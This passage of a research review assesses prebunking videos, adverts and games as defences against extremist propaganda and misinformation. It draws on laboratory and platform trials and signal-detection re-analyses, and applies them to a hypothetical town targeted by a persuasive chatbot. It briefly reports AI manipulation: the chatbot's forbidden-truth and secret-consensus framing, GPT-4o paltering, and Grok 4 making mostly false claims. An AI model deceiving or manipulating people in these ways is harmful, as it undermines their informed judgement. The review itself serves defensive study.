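The researchers also measured *motivational threat*, the wish to defend one's current views from attack. The inoculation essay increased it, and this increase accounted for a small part of the students' resistance to the film. This gives some support to McGuire's idea that people have to feel exposed before they prepare a defence. Students who read the inoculation essay also said they had thought more analytically, but the comparison group had read facts about sushi, which give a reader less to reason about than arguments about a terrorist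 attack. In any case, analytic thinking did not reliably explain why the essay worked.

The forbidden-truth frame is aimed at people who already distrust the authorities, and the trial doesn't show whether the essay worked on such students. Students' general level of trust was unrelated to their opinion of the film, but the trust questions covered religious and educational institutions, friends, family and neighbours, and not the government, which the film accuses.

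The essay also had the advantage of rebutting the film's theory only minutes before the students watched the film. Unlike a chatbot, the film could not adapt to their objections.

### Recognising a trope and believing it

The largest set of lessons on the manipulation techniques behind a single kind of hatred comes from PERIL, the lab that produced the briefing on prebunking and online hate. Its *Countering Antisemitic Manipulation Online* summarises two studies that PERIL ran between January and July 2026 with Boundless, an organisation that works against antisemitism. The first study had 2,394 American adults and the second had 3,698. Participants either watched a short video about the manipulation technique behind one antisemitic narrative or watched nothing. They then looked for the same technique in a new post that had nothing to do with Jews.

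The first study, on Holocaust denial and distortion, used a video to teach people to recognise manufactured doubt, which uses misleading questions to undermine settled facts. Immediately after the video, 72% of viewers recognised the technique, compared with 43% of people who had not watched it. Some of this advantage remained in later tests. The second study covered three more narratives.

| Technique | Narrative in the video | Recognised it without the video | Recognised it after the video | Gain in percentage points |
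|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufactured doubt | Holocaust denial and distortion | 43% | 72% | 29 |
| Scapegoating | Jews secretly control society | 43% | 73% | 30 |
| False causation | Jews orchestrate immigration | 23% | 58% | 35 |
| Collective blame | All Jews answer for Israel's actions | 66% | 87% | 21 |

Viewers were worst at recognising false causation but improved most on it, because so few could recognise it to begin with. Most could already spot collective blame, which left less room for improvement. PERIL nevertheless describes scapegoating as the easiest technique to teach and false causation as the hardest.

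These gains are large, and PERIL reports that viewers did not achieve them by calling everything manipulative. But some of the improvement may come from learning vocabulary. Someone who has never heard of "manufactured doubt" might sense that a post is dishonest without being able to say how, and a video would teach them the term in under a minute. Because the comparison groups watched nothing, the studies also can't separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of having just watched something about manipulation.

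In the first study, a human presented some of the videos and a clearly labelled AI avatar presented others. Viewers liked and trusted the avatar noticeably less but learned just as much from it. This fits Braddock's finding that a researcher and a former extremist were equally good messengers. Using avatars would also make prebunks much cheaper to produce and update, which matters if supporters of a plan keep changing its name. But the avatar was teaching viewers to recognise a technique, which they could learn without trusting it. People may need to trust a speaker more when the speaker is telling them what political scientists think or what a charter would do.

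After watching the collective-blame video, 87% of people recognised the technique, up from 66% without it, but the video also made the antisemitic trope seem slightly more credible to them. PERIL found the same increase in credibility when it retested the video and when it tested a slightly altered script. None of the other videos did any harm.

PERIL does not explain why this happened. One possibility is that the video had to repeat the accusation to explain it, and some viewers remembered the accusation better than the explanation. Another is that it linked the trope to a real, bitterly disputed conflict, so viewers with strong opinions about Israel's government found something in the accusation to agree with. Either way, a designer who had measured only recognition would have seen a clear improvement and released the video. A Tarnbridge prebunk that quotes complaints about newcomers could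 have the same problem, particularly if some are true of some newcomers. The town should test whether the prebunk makes residents think worse of their neighbours.

If recognizing propaganda doesn't reliably reduce belief in it, a prebunk may need to do more than teach recognition. Relihan and Dashtgard (2025), in *Psychological Vaccination*, tested four kinds of video against antisemitic messages in an experiment that had 4,893 participants and focused on young adults. Only videos that combined inoculation with a *counter-narrative* reduced agreement with the messages, by 7.3%. Inoculation explains what is wrong with the propaganda, while a counter-narrative offers a different account of the people or events in it.

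This result supports Fransen and colleagues' objection that a lesson about techniques gives people no reason to hold the belief under attack. In Tarnbridge, the inoculation would explain that nobody can check the opinions of unnamed political scientists. The counter-narrative might describe a nurse who moved to the town four years ago, pays taxes there, works nights at its clinic, and would lose her vote under the plan. A resident who heard both would know why the chatbot's argument is weak and what is wrong with its conclusion.

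The combined videos also increased disgust by 19%, which Relihan and Dashtgard regard as part of the protection. Researchers disagree about how much a prebunk works through emotion. Hughes (2025), whose team at American University also makes videos against antisemitism, told a US government commission that prebunking addresses the emotional and instinctive reasons people adopt harmful views. Lewandowsky and Yesilada describe their kind of inoculation as essentially rational, and their animation made people no angrier at the extremist videos.

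Both could be right about their own materials. But designers should be careful with disgust, because viewers can feel it towards people as well as messages. A video that left residents disgusted by neighbours who support the plan would worsen the town's quarrel, and those neighbours could cite it as proof that the authorities despise them.

### How large the effects were

The trials used different scales, so this section expresses their results in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. With an effect of 0.3, a randomly chosen inoculated person would be more resistant than a randomly chosen person who wasn't inoculated about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Saleh and colleagues report the figure for *Radicalise*, and the others can be calculated from the averages and test results in each trial.

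| Trial | What the prebunk dealt with | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saleh and colleagues | Recruitment techniques | Seeing messages as manipulative | 0.71 |
| Lewandowsky and Yesilada | Techniques, on neutral topics | Finding the video unreliable | 0.31 |
| | | Disagreeing with the video | 0.19 |
| | | Not supporting its ideas | 0.16 (could be chance) |
| Braddock | The propaganda's own claims | Finding the group less credible | 0.32 |
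| | | Not intending to support it | 0.29 |
| Bessarabova and colleagues | The film's conspiracy theory | Rejecting the film's claim | 0.46 |

Prebunks seem to help people notice manipulation more than they change what people think of the message's ideas. The clearest evidence comes from Lewandowsky and Yesilada, because they measured several outcomes in the same people. Their animation had the largest effect on how reliable the propaganda video seemed, a smaller effect on agreement with it, and the smallest on support for it.

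The pattern is weaker where the prebunk answered the propaganda's claims. Braddock's message reduced support almost as much as it reduced credibility, and the essay about the September 11 attacks had a larger effect on opinion than the neutral animation had on any outcome. These trials differ in their participants, propaganda and questions, so the comparison is only suggestive. But two other studies suggest the same thing. In the Australian project, the targeted lesson sometimes worked better than the general one, and in Relihan and Dashtgard's experiment, inoculation reduced agreement only with a counter-narrative.

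For Tarnbridge, this favours a prebunk that addresses heritage-weighted voting by name and defends the newcomers' right to vote, using the car dealer as an example. The drawback is that the town has to know roughly what the chatbot will argue. Tarnbridge knows that the charter is on the ballot, but a town with no referendum coming would have to guess, and might do better with a general lesson even if the protection is weaker.

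### Who took part

Few of these participants were likely recruits to extremism. Braddock and PERIL used general online samples of Americans. Bessarabova and colleagues used students, two-thirds of them aged 18 to 22. In the *Radicalise* trial, 89% of participants were white, 43% were left-wing and 23% were right-wing. Only 4.2% of participants in Lewandowsky and Yesilada's trial were Muslim, so the radical-Islamist video probably had little appeal for most viewers.

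Lewandowsky and Yesilada reply that extremist stories can attract people from outside their usual audience, and that probably several hundred Western converts to Islam went to fight for the Islamic State. That is a reason to include non-Muslims in such a trial, but it doesn't show that the prebunk would work on someone who already feels the video is about their own life.

It is hard to predict how the results would change with a more receptive audience. Someone who already gives an extremist video the lowest possible rating can't rate it lower after a prebunk, so a trial with more sympathetic viewers might find a larger effect. But those viewers would also have more reason to dismiss the prebunk. In the *Radicalise* trial, people with less trust in government tended to see the recruiters' messages as less manipulative. Saleh and colleagues had not planned this analysis and caution against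 drawing strong conclusions from it, but they cite research in Georgia that found the lowest trust in national institutions among the young people most inclined to join an extremist group.

The Australian results are a further reason for caution. The CRIS Consortium reports that inoculation had less effect on some groups and recommends research to identify them. Its qualitative findings suggest that ideology or personal experience may be responsible. It also warns that committed racists might take a prebunk as confirmation of their beliefs. PERIL is more optimistic, saying that the skill its videos teach transfers across demographic and ideological groups, but a committed antisemite could learn to identify scapegoating and still do it.

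People who work against violent extremism often borrow three levels of prevention from public health. *Primary* prevention is for the whole community, *secondary* prevention is for people at risk, and *tertiary* prevention helps those already involved to leave. Almost all the trials here concern primary prevention. That evidence may be enough for Tarnbridge, where residents will vote on the plan and a shift of a few points among those with no strong opinion could decide the result. It is much less useful to the family of someone who has spent six months discussing the newcomers with a sympathetic chatbot.

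*Interventions Targeting Misinformation, Disinformation and Malinformation for Reducing and Countering Violent Extremism* (Moreira de Carvalho, Ramos and colleagues, June 2026) is the plan for a systematic review of whether measures against false or misleading information reduce violent extremism. The researchers found no existing systematic review of this question. They name the trials by Braddock and by Lewandowsky and Yesilada as examples of studies they will include.

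The closest existing review is *Counter-narratives for the prevention of violent radicalisation*, from 2020. It combined 11 randomised trials and found that counter-narratives reduced risk factors for radicalisation by 0.38 standard deviations on average, with a likely range of 0.23 to 0.52. This average is weak evidence about prebunking on its own, because inoculation was one of four techniques in those programmes and the risk factors varied from trial to trial. A planned review, *Effectiveness of Educational Programmes to Prevent and Counter Online Violent Extremist Propaganda*, will cover inoculation alongside media literacy and other teaching, and mentions *Radicalise* as an example.

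Moreira de Carvalho and colleagues will also look at *malinformation*, accurate information taken out of context to deceive. This is close to the paltering that GPT-4o used when instructed to be truthful. They note that al-Qaeda's story was powerful partly because it drew on grievances that Muslims around the world really had. None of the trials above isolates propaganda in which every statement is true, so it is unclear whether a prebunk would help people resist it.

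The planned review will include studies of people who show no sign of extremism, and will check whether results vary with the population, the country, the theory behind the programme and the method of delivery. It can compare the general public with people already drawn to extreme views only if there are enough prebunking studies of each group.

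## Field trials on YouTube and Instagram

In most of the trials against extremist propaganda, people had agreed to sit through a prebunk, and researchers tested them soon afterwards. When a town runs its prebunk as a YouTube advert, residents are there to watch something else. They may skip the advert after five seconds, and may not talk to the chatbot until the next day.

Field trials test prebunks under these conditions, using a method from advertising. To find out whether an advert works, a company withholds it from some users, who serve as controls, and later shows both groups a one-question poll. YouTube offers this tool to advertisers as a "brand lift survey". Researchers can use the poll to measure how well people recognize manipulation techniques by asking which technique a headline uses, instead of which brand of phone they remember.

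Users often don't know they are in a study, which according to *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) makes their behaviour more natural. But researchers give up a lot of control, because the platform limits what they can ask and whom they can reach, and may not tell them who saw the advert.

### The YouTube trial

For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek and colleagues first tested their five technique videos in six laboratory trials with 6,464 Americans. Participants watched either a 90-second prebunk or a clip about freezer burn. They then rated ten posts, each randomly either a manipulative post or a fair one on the same subject. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much each video improved people's ability to tell the two kinds apart.

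| Video | Recognising the technique | Judging trustworthiness | Deciding what to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherence | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 (could be chance) |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.11 (could be chance) |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The sixth trial repeated the test of the emotional-language video a year later, with somewhat larger effects. The scapegoating video, the most relevant to a campaign against newcomers, helped least, possibly because people could already spot scapegoating fairly well.

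For the field study, the researchers chose the videos on emotional language and false dichotomies. Google's Jigsaw unit showed them as adverts to about 5.4 million American adults who had recently watched a political or news video. About 967,000 people, or 18%, watched for at least 30 seconds. Within 24 hours, YouTube offered a random 30% of these viewers a single question, which contained a headline and four possible answers. One headline claimed that we must either improve education or deal with street crime. The question was answered by 11,432 viewers and 11,200 people who had seen neither video.

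Viewers chose the right answer about 5 percentage points more often. This is a good result for an advert, as Google says that YouTube adverts typically raise brand awareness by no more than 1%, according to the University of Cambridge's *Social media experiment reveals potential to 'inoculate' millions of users against misinformation*. But the effect was 0.09 on a standard scale for comparing proportions, below the 0.10 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. It was 0.13 for the false-dichotomy video and 0.05 for the emotional-language video. The effect also varied greatly with the wording of the headline. It was 0.21 for the headline about education and crime, but almost zero for one about an airline's heartwarming treatment of its passengers.

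Even this modest gain may overstate the effect. The treatment group had chosen to keep watching, whereas the controls had never faced that choice. People who will watch 30 seconds about false dichotomies may already be better than average at spotting them. Only about 4% of the viewers offered the question answered it, and they may have been unusual too. All six headlines were manipulative, so the poll couldn't show whether viewers had started to see manipulation in fair headlines.

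Each 30-second view cost about five cents. If the five-point gain is real, the campaign paid roughly a dollar for each additional person who could name the technique. A long conversation with a persuasive chatbot would also cost about five cents under the earlier assumptions, so the town could afford to reach as many residents as the chatbot's operator. However, the advert has only been shown to help people name a technique, whereas a conversation can change what someone believes.

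### The European election campaign

In 2024, Google and Jigsaw ran a much larger campaign with Moonshot, a company that works against online harms. The adverts used a cartoon detective to teach viewers about three techniques: scapegoating, discrediting opponents, and *decontextualisation*, which means removing information from its context to mislead. They ran in France, Germany, Italy, Belgium and Poland from 15 May to 19 June, around the European Parliament elections. They targeted people aged 45 and over and did not mention the elections.

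The campaign is separate from the research paper about its videos. During the campaign, polls on YouTube measured how well 304,565 participants in four countries recognised manipulation techniques within 48 hours of an advert. Moonshot's *Building Resilience to Misinformation in Europe* reports an average gain of 1.53 percentage points. The discrediting video had no effect in Germany or Poland, and the scapegoating video had no effect in Poland.

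For *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, Biddlestone and colleagues ran 13 online survey experiments in 12 countries three months after the vote, with 19,735 people aged 45 and over (19,773 in the paper's methods section). Participants watched either one of the videos or highlights of Lionel Messi's football career, then rated a series of posts. They had agreed to take part, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check. The surveys are therefore closer to laboratory trials than field trials, and their results don't show what the adverts achieved on YouTube.

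The campaign probably reached more than 120 million users across YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. That is the figure given by Moonshot, which helped run the campaign. Biddlestone and colleagues give the same figure for YouTube alone.

The adverts probably reached fewer than 120 million different people. Moonshot lists the audience for each video separately, and these figures add up to almost exactly 120 million across the five countries. In Germany, for example, each of the three videos reached about 13 million people. Moonshot also says the adverts reached everyone in the target age group on YouTube, so many people must have seen more than one video. If nearly everyone saw all three, the campaign reached a little over 40 million people.

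Moonshot also estimated that at least 1.5 million viewers became better at recognising manipulation. It calculated this by multiplying each video's audience by the gain in the polls. This method assumes that poll respondents resembled everyone who saw the advert, and it counts people twice if they improved on two techniques.

The adverts don't seem to have been very memorable. In the later surveys, only about 3% of some 12,600 participants said they had seen the video or another from the same campaign, though many lived in countries where the adverts never ran. Those who remembered one were more confident that they could spot manipulation but tended to be worse at it. They may have been less careful participants, but residents' confidence still isn't a good sign that a town's prebunk has worked.

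### Effects by technique, age and country

The table shows the effects of the 50-second videos in the surveys, again in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Scapegoating | Decontextualisation | Discrediting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling which posts use the technique | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Rating manipulative posts as more manipulative than fair ones | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Preferring to share fair posts over manipulative ones | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
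| Willingness to share manipulative posts | 0.07 | −0.04 | 0.01 (could be chance) |

The scapegoating video made people slightly more willing to share scapegoating posts. The videos seem to have made people more willing to share posts in general, but fair ones more than manipulative ones, so the balance still improved. In Tarnbridge, that could mean a few more posts blaming the newcomers for the town's problems, and a larger increase in fair posts.

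Of these campaigns' videos, the one on decontextualisation came closest to teaching viewers about paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. It helped people name the technique but made them less confident that they could detect it. Biddlestone and colleagues suggest that confidence fell because missing context can take so many forms. But their test posts included a false one, which put a peaceful photograph under a headline about a violent protest, so the results don't show how well viewers would cope with a list of accurate figures about turnout and school budgets.

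The results varied widely between countries. In Germany and Hungary, the videos improved both people's ratings of manipulativeness and their ability to tell which posts used a technique. Only the ratings improved in Belgium, Italy and Poland, and only technique recognition improved in Bulgaria, the Netherlands, Romania and Spain. For decontextualisation, technique recognition improved by 0.28 standard deviations in Spain but worsened by 0.16 in Flemish-speaking Belgium. Some of this variation is probably noise, since a few countries had only about 550 participants. Starting points also differed. People in eastern Europe were already good at recognising scapegoating, so they had less to learn from the video.

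The surveys included nobody under 45, so they can't show whether age matters overall. The effects were generally weaker than in a Hungarian study that tested the same videos on adults of all ages, which suggests that younger people may benefit more.

The most worrying difference for Tarnbridge is that the scapegoating video helped people judge how manipulative posts were only if they had moderate or high political tolerance. The researchers measured tolerance with questions such as whether people who disagree with you politically deserve the same rights as you. Residents who already think some of their neighbours deserve fewer rights are the most likely to support heritage-weighted voting, and this kind of prebunk may help them least.

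### The Instagram trial

*Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger gain on Instagram from a 19-second advert about emotional manipulation. The advert used the example of a fake headline linking yoga to a "terrifying full body cancer". In February 2025, it went to 375,597 people aged 18 to 34 in the United Kingdom. Between one and ten days later, a poll showed users a headline and asked whether it used fearmongering or a false dilemma. Of those who had watched the advert, 59.6% correctly chose fearmongering, compared with 38.2% of the controls, a gain of 21 percentage points.

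This result is based on answers from very few people. Only 45,285 users, or 12% of those who received the advert, watched at least half of it, and the researchers polled no other recipients. Of these users, 403 answered, which is 0.9% of those who watched at least half the advert and 0.1% of everyone who received it. The other 403 of the study's 806 answers came from the control group.

Instagram doesn't let advertisers assign users to groups at random, so the researchers created a control group by not showing the advert to people born in April, July or October. This was a sensible substitute, since birth month has no obvious connection to how well people spot fearmongering. But the researchers compared this control group only with people who had chosen to watch the advert about manipulation, while the control group included people who would have scrolled past it.

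An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 12% of young Instagram users are attentive and would get the question right 60% of the time, while the rest would get it right 35% of the time. Suppose also that only the attentive ones watch the advert, and that it teaches them nothing. The treatment group would then score 60%, and the control group would score

(0.12 × 60%) + (0.88 × 35%) = 38%

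The useless advert would appear to produce a gain of 22 points, almost exactly what the study found.

Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge that people chose whether to watch, but they say any bias from choosing to answer the poll should affect both groups equally. If attentive people are also more likely to answer polls, they would be overrepresented among the controls who answered, which would somewhat reduce the bias from choosing to watch. Viewers of the advert were about 2.6 times as likely to answer as controls. If attentive controls had answered at the viewers' rate, the false gain in the example would fall from 22 points to about 17, which is still most of the reported effect.

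The laboratory trials are a good reason to expect that the advert taught people something, and none of this shows that it failed. But the 21 points could come from learning, self-selection, or any mixture of the two.

Researchers could separate them by polling everyone who received the advert, whether or not they watched it, but people who scrolled past would dilute the effect. If the advert itself caused a 21-point gain among 12% of its audience, the average gain would be about 2.6 points, and researchers would need roughly 7,500 answers per group to detect it reliably. The YouTube trial collected more than that. Researchers could also show the control group an unrelated advert of the same length and compare people who watched half of either one. Unskippable adverts would also help, and Moonshot ran its 20-second videos that way on YouTube in Germany, France and Italy.

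The control group scored only 38% on the poll question, below the 50% expected from guessing, so something about the headline or the answers must have led them towards "false dilemma". The advert may have corrected this misunderstanding simply by making people think of fear.

Five months later, the researchers polled both groups again and received 244 answers from people who had watched the advert and 432 from controls. The gap was still 22 points. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that a message about a single technique is easy to remember. But the effects of prebunks usually fade in controlled follow-ups, and it would be surprising if a 19-second advert lost none of its effect in five months. A difference between the groups that existed before the advert wouldn't be expected to fade. The researchers also can't tell whether any of the same people answered both polls.

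### What people share afterwards

Recognising a technique is only useful if it changes what people believe or do, so in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) measured real posts on Twitter, now X. They ran campaigns in September 2021 and September 2022, using a pool of 967,640 accounts that followed people whose tweets had been flagged as misinformation. One group was meant to see a 30-second version of the emotional-language video, and the other a video about how children learn.

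The prebunk made no meaningful difference. In the first campaign, about 0.47% of each group's tweets with links led to an unreliable site. In the second, the researchers found no consistent change in the anger, fear or sadness of what people posted and shared.

Hardly anyone in the treatment group saw the video, so this result doesn't show that it failed. For privacy reasons, Twitter sent the adverts to only 30% of the accounts on the researchers' list and replaced the rest with similar users. About a quarter of the targeted users saw a video. This means at most 7.5% of the treatment group saw the prebunk, and the researchers couldn't identify them. Even if the video had halved the number of unreliable links those people shared, the figure for the whole group would have fallen only from 0.47% to about 0.45%.

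The researchers also compared tweets from different periods before and after the adverts, such as one hour, six hours or a day. Statistically significant effects appeared, vanished or changed direction depending on the period, so the researchers could easily have reported a success by choosing the period after looking at the results.

There are other reasons to expect only small changes in sharing. For a prebunk to stop someone from sharing a misleading post, that person must be willing to watch it, must learn from it, and must come across the post before forgetting the lesson. They must also be someone who would otherwise have shared the post by mistake. Roozenbeek and colleagues cite research suggesting that most people who share misinformation do so for political reasons or out of habit. They also mention that people who played a quiz about fake accounts retweeted less for a week. But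 those people retweeted less of everything, so they may only have become warier.

Experiments with simulated feeds have had mixed results too. McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, showed 2,430 people in the United Kingdom real misinformation posts on an imitation social media platform. Inoculation reduced engagement with the posts more than "false" tags did. Wang and colleagues, as described earlier, found almost no effect on sharing in a similar setting.

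Despite this uncertainty, researchers sometimes use the YouTube result to predict changes in sharing. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) applies the gain from the false-dichotomy video, the better of the two, to a model of Twitter. The model assumes that the effect carries over to Twitter, lasts a month, and reduces sharing in proportion. The paper states these assumptions openly, but the YouTube trial tested none of them.

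### Google's role

Google was involved in all of these field trials. Jigsaw helped design the videos for the YouTube trial and ran the adverts. Beth Goldberg, a Jigsaw employee, co-wrote the papers on the YouTube trial, the Twitter study and the European videos. Google and Jigsaw funded the European research and the Instagram trial. Three of the Instagram paper's authors worked for Reality Team, which helped run the campaign.

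Google has an interest in the outcome. It sells the advertising space that carries prebunks on YouTube, and teaching users to resist manipulation disrupts its business less than changing what YouTube recommends. Google also holds individual viewing records that could show whether people who saw a prebunk went on to watch fewer misleading videos. Researchers could not test this because YouTube does not release those records.

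There is no sign that Google suppressed unwelcome results. The researchers registered their plans for the YouTube, Twitter and European studies in advance, and reported the missed target on YouTube, the null result on Twitter and the unwanted effects in Europe. Still, a trial by researchers without ties to Google, using YouTube's viewing data, would be more convincing than another poll.

### Testing a prebunk in Tarnbridge

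None of these field trials measured whether prebunking makes people less likely to believe an extreme view or better able to resist one in a conversation. People polled on YouTube and Instagram had to identify a technique in one headline, and the Twitter study counted emotional posts and unreliable links. The campaigns also didn't cover the chatbot's techniques, such as the forbidden-truth frame, euphemistic relabelling and the secret-consensus claim.

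Tarnbridge couldn't fill this gap by copying the Instagram trial. If the town had 10,000 residents and they answered polls at the same rate as in that trial, it would receive about 11 answers from people who had watched the prebunk. A postal trial would be more practical. The town could randomly choose households to receive either the prebunk or a leaflet about recycling, and later send everyone an anonymous survey, with a small payment for returning it. The survey would ask whether people who recently moved to the town should be able to vote, without mentioning heritage or the leaflet. The town should count everyone sent the prebunk, including those who threw it away. Neighbours might discuss the leaflets, which would make the groups more alike and the effect look smaller. It would therefore be better to assign whole streets and run the trial across several towns.

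Testing resistance in a conversation is harder. Researchers could invite the same residents to chat with an AI system that argues for the plan, but doing so before the referendum might change its result. They could instead use an invented policy for another town, tell participants afterwards what the chatbot had left out, and check that nobody still believed its argument.

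## Better judgement or more suspicion

After a prebunk, the residents of Tarnbridge may reject more of the chatbot's claims because they have become better at telling misleading statements from fair ones, or because they have started to doubt everything they read, including the draft charter and the town clerk's description of it. Researchers could not tell these outcomes apart in the YouTube poll, because every headline in it was manipulative.

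A prebunk that taught residents to distrust every source would help the chatbot. It would have much the same effect as the forbidden-truth frame, which gives residents a reason to dismiss official sources. A resident who trusts no source can't check what "heritage-weighted voting" means.

People aren't especially gullible. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that people doubt true news more than they believe false news. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) points out that rejecting the truth can also do more harm than accepting a falsehood. Someone who rejects sound evidence about Covid-19 vaccines puts other people at risk, whereas the belief that 5G towers cause Covid-19 mostly leads to vandalism.

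### Measuring discernment and suspicion separately

Signal detection theory measures better judgement and greater suspicion with separate numbers. According to Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation*, the theory came out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War. An operator who reports every blip as an aircraft will never miss an aircraft but will also raise the alarm over static.

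Suppose a resident reads some statements and calls each one true or false. Let H be the share of false statements that the resident calls false, and F the share of true statements that the resident calls false. Discernment (d′) and response bias (c) are then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A higher d′ means better discernment. A negative c means the resident leans towards calling things false, and a positive c means the resident leans towards calling them true.

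The table compares two invented lessons that look equally good to anyone who counts only the falsehoods people catch.

| | False statements called false (H) | True statements called false (F) | Discernment (d′) | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any lesson | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| After a lesson that adds only suspicion | 75% | 46% | 0.77 | −0.29 |
| After a lesson that improves judgement | 75% | 30% | 1.20 | −0.08 |

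How much harm the first lesson does depends on how much of what people read is false. If 10 of every 100 statements are false, the suspicious resident catches 1.5 more falsehoods than before and wrongly rejects about 14 more truths.

Suspicion would do better in a conversation with a dishonest chatbot. When Costello and colleagues told Grok 4 to argue for conspiracy theories, 82% of its supporting claims were false, so a person who doubted all of them would usually have been right. That doubt does harm when it spreads to the clerk's leaflet, and warnings that lower people's trust in AI carry the same risk.

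### The dispute over discernment

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham applied this theory to five published papers on two games, *Bad News* and the five-minute *Go Viral!*, which is about Covid-19 misinformation. Researchers who favour inoculation wrote the papers, and most of the papers concluded that the games helped people spot misinformation. Players rated true and false news items on seven-point scales before and after playing. In most of the studies, a control group played *Tetris* or no game.

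In the largest study, 13,564 *Bad News* players became slightly better at telling true items from false ones. But the true items were that Donald Trump wanted to build a border wall and that Britain would leave the European Union. Players already rated these 6.10 out of 7 for reliability, and the game was unlikely to make them doubt such well-known facts.

A later study of 198 people used more obscure items, such as a true post about television viewership of the Super Bowl hitting a ten-year low and a false one about a pay dispute delaying *Game of Thrones*. The original paper reported only the ratings of false posts, which fell after the game. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found that ratings of the true posts had also fallen, with no reliable change in discernment.

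Across all five papers, discernment improved by 0.17 standard deviations after the games and by 0.09 in the control groups, which played *Tetris* or did nothing. That difference could easily be due to chance. The shift towards calling things false was 0.57 after the games and 0.16 in the control groups, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

Researchers often compare how much ratings of false items fall with how much ratings of true items fall, but this comparison can make suspicion look like better judgement. Suppose someone calls 29% of false items and 2% of true items false. After a lesson that adds only suspicion, those figures might rise to 44% and 5%. The first has risen by 15 points and the second by only 3, which looks like a success, but d′, which measures how well the person tells true items from false ones, is about 1.5 both times.

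The re-analysis gives stronger evidence that the games increased suspicion than that they failed to improve discernment. Based on the published figures, the games' true effect on discernment could be anywhere between about −0.2 and 0.4 standard deviations, which includes worthwhile gains. Several of the studies also used only two or three true items, too few to measure how people treat true news in general.

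Hoes and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, found that measures against misinformation also made people more sceptical of true information. Stafford presents this as an independent test of inoculation, but Guo and colleagues cite it as evidence about fact-checks and media-literacy tips. If Guo and colleagues are right, the study shows that measures related to prebunking risk creating general distrust, but it doesn't confirm the result for the two games.

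Supporters of inoculation replied with a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which re-analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants in total. Both games and videos improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable news, and neither made people more suspicious overall.

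Stafford considers this strong evidence but notes that all the data came from the team's own research group. If the experiments shared a flaw, such as false items that were unrealistically easy to spot, combining 33 of them would not remove it. Stafford has moved back towards thinking that inoculation works but still sees room for doubt.

Few researchers have published the figures that would help settle this. A 2023 review, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, covered 42 studies. Of these, 31 reported how credible people found misinformation, but only 12 reported how well people told it apart from credible information.

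### Manipulative or false

Part of the disagreement may come from differences in what counts as a right answer. In some trials people have to tell manipulative posts from fair ones, and in others, true claims from false ones. A lesson about scapegoating should help with the first task, but it helps with the second only if scapegoating is more common in false claims than in true ones.

This distinction may explain why the video Pennycook and colleagues tested improved accuracy only when paired with an accuracy prompt. In the terms used here, the combination lowered F. Perhaps the video taught people to notice emotional language, and the prompt reminded them that emotional language doesn't determine whether a headline is true.

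*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* tested people on true and false statements supporting action on climate change, and on true and false statements favouring delay. An inoculation about accuracy made people slightly better at identifying false statements in favour of delay, by 0.11 standard deviations. It made no meaningful difference to their judgements of the other statements, so it didn't make them more distrustful in general.

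This is reassuring, but it also suggests a limit. The inoculation left true statements in favour of delay as believable as before, and paltering uses true statements to mislead. A resident with the same training might catch a false turnout figure but accept ten accurate ones that the chatbot had picked to mislead.

### Six videos and their side effects

Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Tune in to the prebunking network!*, show how much the balance between judgement and suspicion can vary between prebunks. They made six videos of 60 to 90 seconds and tested three on 1,583 people in the United Kingdom and three on 1,603 in the United States. The control groups watched a video about freezer burn. Everyone then rated how manipulative various posts were. Each manipulative post had a fair counterpart on the same subject, and participants saw one or the other.

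The table gives each video's effect on posts about its own topic, in standard deviations.

| Video | Rating manipulative posts as manipulative | Telling manipulative posts from fair ones |
|---|---|---|
| Polarisation | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Conspiracy theories | 0.30 | 0.17 (could be chance) |
| Fake experts | 0.21 | 0.02 (could be chance) |
| Whataboutism | 0.22 | 0.16 (could be chance) |
| Moving the goalposts | 0.23 | 0.04 (could be chance) |
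| Straw man | 0.29 | 0.23 |

A trial without fair posts would have counted all six videos as successes. With them, only the videos on polarisation and straw-man arguments reliably improved discernment. (A second, exploratory analysis was kinder, and found improvements for every video except the one on moving the goalposts.)

The goalposts video made people rate fair posts on its topic as 0.19 standard deviations more manipulative, which cancelled nearly all its benefit. In the video, a quiz contestant argues that cows can't lay eggs, and a rival objects that this ignores a farmer who saw a cow lay one two weeks ago. Viewers argued with this video more than with the others, and Biddlestone and colleagues suspect that some found it confusing or disagreed with it.

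They conclude that the other five videos are likely to improve detection without making people more distrustful. But two of those five raised suspicion of fair posts on topics they didn't cover. People who watched the fake-experts video were more suspicious of fair posts about polarisation (by 0.28) and about conspiracies (by 0.22). The polarisation video increased suspicion of fair posts about conspiracies by 0.21. A town that tested its prebunk only on statements about voting might therefore not notice if residents came to trust, say, health advice less.

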